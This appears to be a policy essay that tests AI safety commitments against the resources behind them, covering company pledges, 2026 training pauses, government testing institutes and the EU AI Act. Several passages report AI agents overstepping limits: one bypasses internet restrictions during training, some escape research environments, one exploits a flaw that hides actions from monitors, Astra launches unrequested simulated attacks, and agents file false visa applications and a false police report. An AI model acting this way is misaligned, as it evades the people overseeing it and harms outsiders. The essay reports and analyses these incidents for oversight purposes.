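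The best objection to the solvency test is that people often publish plans in order to create the means of carrying them out. If plans could rely only on existing means, nobody could propose a new agency or alliance. Lippmann's book and NSC-68 both argued for means that the United States did not yet have.

Amodei calls his theory of how this works the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says other companies then nearly always become more interested in those practices. The pledge on evaluators is some evidence for his theory, since Altman matched it at once and a White House accord later advocated similar steps. But the effect was weaker than the pledge, and the approach has worked best for a measure that costs relatively little.

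Creating means in this way can also increase the means required. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race toward more powerful AI as well as better safety practices. If he is right, C may grow faster than M.

An author who intends to create the missing means should name them and say who would have to supply them. The author should also give those actors a reason to act, preferably by bearing some of the burden first, and have something useful to do if they refuse. An author who merely assumes the means will exist writes that governments will inspect or that companies will agree, and bases the later steps on that.

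By this standard, Amodei is mostly trying to create means. He acknowledged that coordination would need government support, Anthropic paid for the first step and part of the second, and the evaluators are useful even if nothing else happens. Anthropic also wants states to remain free to regulate unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as its own framework. OpenAI's November proposal comes closer to assuming that the means exist, because it depends on an agreement among rivals without saying who would verify it. Anthropic may still fail to secure the means it needs. If Congress and Beijing have not acted by September 2027, it will have its evaluators, perhaps some help from the states, and whatever delay it can manage alone.

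## Can AI developers keep their safety promises?

A safety promise may later require an AI company to give chips to its safety researchers, delay a product, or stop training a model while its competitors continue. Most people who write plans for AI depend on someone else's means, but a company usually controls what it has promised. A company that breaks a promise may have lacked the means to keep it, or may have preferred to use them for something else.

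### Twenty percent of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team. The team was to work out how to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within four years. In an opinion piece that month, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, Shapira noted that Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, would make this work his main focus.

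The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and his co-lead, Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI folded the team into its other research (Goldman, 2024, in Fortune). In a post quoted by Wccftech, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* cited unnamed people familiar with the team's work who said it never got the promised compute (Kahn, 2024). Quartz, citing the same report, said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. According to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share of computing power at 1 to 2 percent.

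The promise was vague enough to give OpenAI some leeway. One of Fortune's sources said the company never settled whether it meant 20 percent a year for four years or 5 percent a year for four years. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units and the company's total then tripled every year, five units a year would be 5 percent of the total at the start, 1.7 percent after one year and 0.6 percent after two. But the team lasted only ten months, and on these assumptions even the narrowest reading would have required about 2 percent or more throughout.

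OpenAI had the means to keep this promise but lacked the will, since it had the chips and used them for other work. Any argument that products had to come first because they paid for future compute applied equally in July 2023, when its leaders made the promise.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI, an AI governance research organization, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

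Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now promises to publish safety goals, grade its own progress toward them, and issue regular reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on outside review of those reports. The company had revised the policy four more times by July.

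Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, so it was hard to tell when the pledge applied. Second, if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

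In the solvency formula, Anthropic reduced C by giving up a commitment that competition had made too burdensome to keep. It was always able to pause, since any company can stop training a model, but it doubted that pausing alone would make anyone safer.

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, called its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Critics have a good case, because a promise to pause matters only when pausing is hard, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as pausing became harder. Competition was also easy to foresee in 2023. GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's had by then become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

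Anthropic can reply that its policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. It is also better to withdraw a promise openly than to keep it as a bluff. But withdrawing the pledge did not reduce the danger it was meant to address, and nobody else took over the commitment.

### The pauses of 2026

Voluntary pauses continued, however. OpenAI paused some of its training within six months of Anthropic's change, and both companies soon did more.

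| What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, announced August 31 |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 |
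| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Canceled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed 50 days later |

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July and early tests suggested that a new model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar figure. At first, OpenAI bore the cost alone. Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

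The best figure for the resources a safety measure requires is for monitoring. OpenAI estimated that watching its models for dangerous behavior adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run them. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring now covers all training and testing with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra. The match with the percentage in the 2023 pledge is a coincidence, and the monitoring figure is a share of a smaller total. Still, OpenAI was willing to commit substantial compute on a continuing basis after its own agents had caused an incident.

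OpenAI was less successful at making the new safeguards work. It was willing to keep its promise but lacked a reliable way to do so. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the August rules require staff to stop a training run immediately if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. On September 20 an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to intervene. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

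OpenAI abandoned that run for good and paused the training of its other top models until it had fixed the gap and tested its defenses again. It resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but did not announce this until October 23. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the live internet, though OpenAI said it found no easy way for them to do so without its monitors detecting them.

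On September 28 OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on November 17, days before Anthropic's initial public offering (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

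OpenAI then missed its sales targets. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, says annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook. People familiar with the matter mostly blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2. The pauses might have contributed by disrupting work on the model, but the report does not suggest that they did.

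Auton AI News' *This Week in AI* (2026) gave an unconfirmed figure of $500,000 a day for the cost of reviewing the agents' misbehavior. If that figure is right, the review costs about $180 million a year, which is less than half a percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue.

A long pause would be much harder to afford. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September but had committed to around $750 billion of computing by 2030. It needs rapid growth to pay those bills, and it loses far more money than Anthropic. A company in that position can stop training for 11 days and probably for some months, but if it stopped for two years, it might be unable to pay for the chips it has already ordered.

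The 2026 pauses show that companies will accept delays of weeks, even when a competitor doesn't stop. This weakens Anthropic's argument that a company cannot pause alone, but only for short pauses. OpenAI stopped to fix problems its engineers knew how to fix, whereas Anthropic's old pledge had no time limit and would have applied even if nobody knew how to make the next model safe.

OpenAI still has a promise of this kind. In September it committed to slowing or stopping work on systems it finds itself "unable to sufficiently safeguard", and cited the August pause as an example of doing so. But the company itself decides when the risk is unacceptable, so it can avoid slowing or stopping by judging the risk acceptable.

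### Scoring the companies

Outsiders can check some safety promises from public documents. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion.

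| | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 53% |
| OpenAI (highest) | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13% |
| Labeling AI-made content | 92% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without publishing anything about it. Some high scores are just as hard to interpret. Half the companies did not make models that produce sound or images, so they could hardly fail on labeling such content. The eight that did averaged 84 percent.

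All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Companies seem to keep the promises that require little sacrifice or bring in customers, though a study of published documents is also more likely to find evidence for promises that companies like to publicize.

The method also gives credit for activity regardless of how much a company had promised. OpenAI passed the indicator on advancing safety research for a period in which it dissolved the Superalignment team, though it failed the indicator on empowering its trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues were scoring the White House commitments, which did not include the 20 percent pledge.

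### Protecting model weights

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and a rival that steals them can catch up while the developer pauses. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that publishing every detail of a company's security would help thieves, so a low score here is weaker evidence of a broken promise than a low score on the other commitments.

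A better measure would be which attackers a company can keep out. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Wang and colleagues cite, defines five security levels this way.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
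| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, the standard it claimed to meet did not cover attacks by states that specifically targeted it. A company that promises to keep its weights safe from every state therefore lacks the means to keep that promise, however willing it is. It could get closer by spending more, but an intelligence service that badly wants the weights can also put more money into stealing them.

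The White House commitments didn't say which attackers the companies had to stop. A company could claim to have kept the promise with security that would stop criminals but not a foreign government.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company agreed to take four steps:

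- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure they don't hack other systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and see that problems are fixed.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The text says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting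 but did not sign, although both companies had made the 2023 commitments.

The companies can probably carry out all four steps, assuming that enough qualified auditors exist. But the accord is easy to keep because it leaves out the most demanding promises, such as stopping training, delaying a release or publishing what auditors find.

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by requiring an outside check. Wang and colleagues had criticized those commitments for vague wording and for giving the public no way to verify them. But the accord is still vague, since it names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will work out the standards among themselves.

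Outside evaluators can find problems that public documents don't reveal. On October 22, the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, and OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models three weeks before their report.

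## Can government AI bodies do what they are asked to do?

Since 2023, several governments have set up expert bodies to test frontier models, but most depend on AI companies to provide the models. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the largest, can learn a lot about a model before its release but has no power to stop the release.

Whether a government AI body is solvent depends on what its government expects of it. In July 2025 a British minister said the AI Security Institute existed to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025). A hundred good researchers might manage that. But ministers also cite the institute when asked how they are protecting the country, which is a much larger commitment.

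### Testing by agreement

Britain founded its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work on risks with security implications, from chemical and biological weapons to cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

By March 2026 the institute employed more than 100 technical staff, had access agreements with the major developers, and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

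No British law requires companies to provide that access. In an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, an MP called the reliance on voluntary commitments insufficient, and the minister pointed to existing rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots. Those powers may help someone harmed by a chatbot, but they don't give the institute a right to examine a model still in the laboratory.

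The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards but does not regulate. CAISI tests American models for national security risks, assesses foreign ones, and drafts voluntary guidelines. It signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

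In June 2026 President Trump ordered a system for the government to examine frontier models before release, but this system is also voluntary, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

Other countries have set up smaller AI safety institutes. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years in 2024. Japan opened one the same year inside a government technology agency, and its 2025 AI law contains no penalties. South Korea planned for about 30 staff and has gone further on legal powers, with an AI law that took effect in January 2026. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is very little for a frontier developer.

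### Why the spending gap misleads

The table compares the two largest of these bodies with one of the companies they test. The British figures come from the institute's published budget and job advertisements, the American budget comes from Congress's 2024 appropriation, and the figure for OpenAI's stock awards was calculated by The Wall Street Journal.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | OpenAI |
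|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to demand an unreleased model | None | None | Owns its models |
| Money | About £66 million in 2025–26 | Up to $10 million set aside in 2024 | About $750 billion committed to computing by 2030 |
| Pay of technical specialists | Up to about £145,000 | Mostly under $200,000 | Stock awards averaging about $1.5 million per employee in 2025 |

OpenAI's commitments come to about $175 billion a year, roughly 2,000 times the British institute's budget. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Mike Dixon put the leading companies' AI spending this year at about £500 billion and Britain's total at roughly 0.3 percent of that, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

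These ratios are a poor guide to how much the institute needs, just as an aircraft manufacturer's budget is a poor guide to what an aviation regulator needs. Most of a developer's computing goes to training models and running them for customers, and a tester does neither.

A better estimate starts with the cost of the tests. Suppose one run of a long test costs $5,000, and testers want to run each of 20 tests 10 times. That comes to $1 million per model. Running each test 100 times would cost $10 million, as much as Congress set aside for the American body in 2024. Developers often supply the computing for tests of their own models, which saves public money but makes the testers more dependent on the developers.

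Comparing pay is more informative, because governments and companies compete for the same few people. Some researchers will accept a large pay cut for public service or for early access to every company's models. Security clearance further reduces the number of candidates, since applicants in Britain normally need to have lived there for several years.

In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). If the money has to last four years, it adds £30 million a year, an increase of about 45 percent over the 2025–26 budget. If it could all be spent in one year, the budget would nearly triple, though the institute would probably struggle to hire that fast.

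The same budget gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. A separate AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and £200 million in credits for AI models from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic (TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*). Credits cost the companies less than their face value and can be spent only on the donors' products. That may not matter much for detecting disease outbreaks, but it would be awkward if the lab had to criticize a donor's model.

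### What the tests have found

In April 2026 the UK institute published its evaluation of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. The model succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level security exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it 10 times on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three runs, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

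The simulated network had no defenders responding to the attack, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. The sample was also small. With three successes in 10 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Thirty successes in 100 runs would narrow that range to about 21 to 40 percent, at 10 times the cost. Ten runs were enough to show that a model could complete the attack, which was probably the most urgent thing to learn.

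The institute then tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra carried out an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its assignment, The Next Web reported in September. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3 percent. Companies have little commercial reason to look for this kind of evidence about whether agents stay within their instructions.

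In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

The bodies have also produced useful public knowledge. CAISI reported in September 2025 that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. The British institute's testing software, Inspect, is free, so a small country can use it without first paying for its own. DSIT describes Inspect as an international reference point.

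### When the work falls due at once

Thirty models between November 2023 and March 2026 is an average of only about one a month. But companies often release models within weeks of each other, and a test can't inform the decision to release a model if it starts after the release. The institute therefore needs enough staff for its busiest month, and some of them can do longer research in quieter months.

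Companies also decide how much time testers get. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. More staff can run more tests in a week, but they can't speed up the work of designing a new test after an unexpected result. A right to a minimum testing period would help give testers time for that work at very little public cost.

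New tests also go out of date quickly. If models go from failing every expert-level exercise to passing nearly three-quarters of them in a year, the exercises will soon be almost useless for comparing models. Harder tests take longer to write and run, so the institute's costs would rise even if the number of models stayed the same.

After Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026, he disbanded DSIT and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned that any such reorganization takes 12 months, which he said was equivalent to three generations of frontier models.

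Ruth Anderson, answering for the government, said the AI minister would now attend Cabinet. Being close to the prime minister may also get the institute's warnings heard sooner. If the researchers keep their contracts, computers and access agreements, the move could delay their work by much less than a year. Tarassenko's estimate applies better to a whole department than to a small institute inside one.

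### Who will do the audits?

American states have begun to rely on private auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of AI auditors. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator but relies mainly on companies' own safety plans and incident reports.

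A state that uses outside audits doesn't have to hire its own experts. But these audits don't increase the number of experts, and a registry can only list existing auditors.

The number of qualified auditors depends on what the audit should cover. To check whether a company followed its published safety plan, an auditor reads records, interviews staff and confirms that tests took place. Large accounting firms employ thousands of people who can do most of that, and professional bodies offer certificates in AI auditing. Judging whether the safety plan is any good, or whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested, requires people who have worked on frontier models. They gain that experience mostly at AI companies, a few nonprofits and the government institutes.

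The White House Accord will test the supply of qualified auditors before Illinois does. At a meeting on December 3, 2026, the six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. METR placed six people at Anthropic. If all six companies wanted a team of that size, they would need 36 people who understand frontier models well enough to question the engineers who build them.

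Finding thirty-six specialists is possible, but most of them already have jobs, and the companies would all want their auditors at the same time. A company that can't find a suitable specialist in four weeks could still meet the deadline by hiring an ordinary audit firm. Illinois's 2028 date allows about a year more, which is enough time to train experienced engineers in auditing but probably not to train accountants as frontier AI specialists.

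It is also hard for auditors to stay independent when the companies they audit choose and pay them. American accounting had the same problem. The energy company Enron had paid its auditor large fees, and after Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, has suggested a similar approach for AI. Auditors would report to company boards, and officials could verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Those officials would need enough expertise to tell a good audit from a bad one.

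### The Super Intelligence Force

Kupor is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026. In the announcement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026), Trump asked the group to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead in AI. He named four leaders but did not specify any staff, budget or legal powers.

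The chair and three vice chairs all have other jobs. Jay Clayton, the chair, is director of national intelligence. He has no background in the technology industry, though he once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees company disclosure and audits. The other vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Like Inskip in 1937, the Force must coordinate departments without having one of its own.

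The White House's Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period to answer questions about how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That puts the deadline at about February 12, 2027. Its report to Trump will cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* in Hindustan Times. The first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

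The Force has asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a separate report on AI risk. Its members are unpaid, and the Energy Department supports it from existing appropriations, under the order reproduced in the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*. The American Institute of Physics found only one university scientist among the early appointees, who included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sergey Brin, a former president of Google's parent company. The council can set up technical advisory groups, so it could bring in people who test models professionally. Unless it does, technology executives will be judging the risks of an industry in which several of them have large stakes.

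The Force can draw on some of the authority of federal agencies. The FTC can sue companies for deceiving the public, and it might have a case against a company that announced an independent audit and never held one. The Justice Department has formed its own task force to work with Clayton's, and the new unit inherits the staff and open matters of an earlier one, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. But its prosecutors will mainly pursue criminals and foreign governments that misuse AI, and they can enforce only existing laws.

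Early incidents showed how much the Force depends on companies for information. During tests between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). None was processed. One agent also sent Philadelphia police a false report of a killing. Anthropic found the incidents in late September and told the authorities, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

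The Force responded that notifying the government was "not optional" and that it would not tolerate delays. It named no penalty, and Clayton was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory. Michael is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and other problems. A company that wants good relations with Washington may well use it. But no federal agency watches what happens inside the laboratories, so a company would risk little by hiding an embarrassing incident unless someone else found out.

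Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. Its defenders can point out that it has at least set dates for the accord. By January 31, 2027, the six companies are supposed to have minimum standards for their internal controls and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees that will review compliance. Clayton's group can easily check whether the companies meet those dates, but to find out whether the controls work, it would have to borrow experts from CAISI or rely on the auditors the companies had just hired.

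## Could the EU enforce the AI Act on its original schedule?

The European Union has legal powers that the British and American testing bodies lack. Its AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, lets officials demand documents from AI developers, test their models and fine them. But the EU was ready to enforce only part of the Act on its original schedule. It kept the original dates for banned practices and general-purpose models but postponed the heaviest duties, those for high-risk systems, six days before they were due to begin.

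### What the Act requires

The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Among the systems it allows, it puts much heavier duties on those it classes as high-risk, which fall into two groups. One group covers sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The other covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

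Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include these rules, and the member states and Parliament added them later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the timetable. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and summarize its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

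The dates in the table come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

| Duties | First due | Due now | Main means needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged | National authorities |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with fines a year later | Unchanged | The EU's AI Office |
| Labeling chatbots and deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Mostly unchanged | National authorities, AI Office |
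| High-risk uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | Standards, national authorities, a few certifiers |
| High-risk products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | Standards, national authorities, certifiers |

### The missing standards

A harmonised standard turns a broad legal duty into a technical procedure. A company that follows the procedure gets a presumption of conformity: authorities assume it has met the matching part of the Act unless they can show otherwise. Companies don't have to use the standards, but without them each company has to work out what the law requires, and regulators in 27 countries may disagree with its interpretation.

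In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by the end of April 2025. The Act became law more than a year after this request, so their joint committee, JTC 21, began work before the text was final. The organizations then missed a deadline in the fall of 2025 and aimed for the end of 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. According to the blog adamleonsmith, the delay was partly due to a tight timetable and the organizations' limited resources. JTC 21 was also unusually large and diverse, which slowed consensus, and some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international work.

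In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final formal vote on a late standard if the earlier public consultation went well. They called this exceptional and temporary, and said they would deal with any comments in the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They also gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought these shortcuts could undermine consensus. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, also asked for a more open process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

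CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, on quality management, on July 12, 2026. Companies can rely on a standard only after the Commission has checked that it matches the law (European Commission, *General FAQ*). This one took effect on October 14 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). Companies that follow it are presumed to comply with only one article of the Act (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). If the high-risk duties had begun on August 2, companies would have waited 73 days for that standard and longer for standards on the other duties.

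The Commission also missed its own deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group quoted by IAPP, said lawmakers should give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves".

### National authorities and certifiers

By August 2, 2025, each member state had to name at least one authority to check AI systems on the market and at least one to approve the private bodies that certify products. Many missed the deadline, including Germany, which had not yet passed the necessary law. Even a government that had chosen a regulator might not have given it legal powers, so a count of named authorities would overstate how many could act.

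The bans had already applied for six months by then. In a country with no authority, someone who suspected an employer of using emotion recognition had no AI regulator to complain to.

This shortage was easier to avoid than the shortage of standards. Writing a standard for an untried legal requirement is hard, and no government could have done it alone. But every member state already had regulators for product safety and data protection, and could have given one of them the job of enforcing the Act. Hiring AI specialists for that regulator would have taken longer, but many governments had not even legally designated one.

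The shortage of certifiers was a good reason to postpone the rules for medical devices but not those for hiring software. Hiring software is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and providers of most high-risk systems on that list can assess their systems themselves. Only the biometric systems on the list, such as remote face recognition, currently involve outside certification.

### The AI Office

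The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. In 2024 the Commission said the office would employ more than 140 people, and by 2025 the office had about 125. Unlike the British institute's count of technical staff, that total includes lawyers, economists and administrators. Only two of the office's original five units dealt mainly with regulation and safety, while the other three promoted AI in industry, research and public services.

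A panel of independent scientists advises the office, which has also appointed a lead scientific adviser. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for help testing models for dangers such as weapons development and loss of control. But in September 2026 the Commission was still building secure environments where it could test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

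The law that postponed the high-risk duties also gave the office more to do. The office is now solely responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. When a national authority asks it to act against such a system, the office has four months to say whether it will.

Its powers also grew. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets officials enter a company's premises, copy its records and seal its offices when they investigate these systems. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, or almost $7 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion. But the right of entry covers only premises in the EU, and the leading American developers do most of their work elsewhere.

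Under the same law, the office is to receive "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". In practice, the office already has its new duties but must compete for funding each year. It can recover the cost of a case from a company that broke the rules, but it must first pay the investigators who prove the violation.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the delay on November 19, 2025, in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The bill was part of a wider package to simplify EU digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The proposal would have started the high-risk duties 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the dates that now apply. Parliament and the member states replaced this conditional start with fixed dates.

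Parliament approved the final text on June 16, 2026, and the Council, where the member states vote, followed on June 29. The law took effect on July 27, 250 days after the Commission proposed it, while the original Act had taken more than three years. Even so, Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published, redefining deadlines* said the publication came "at the very last minute", since companies had to keep preparing for August 2 until the change was certain.

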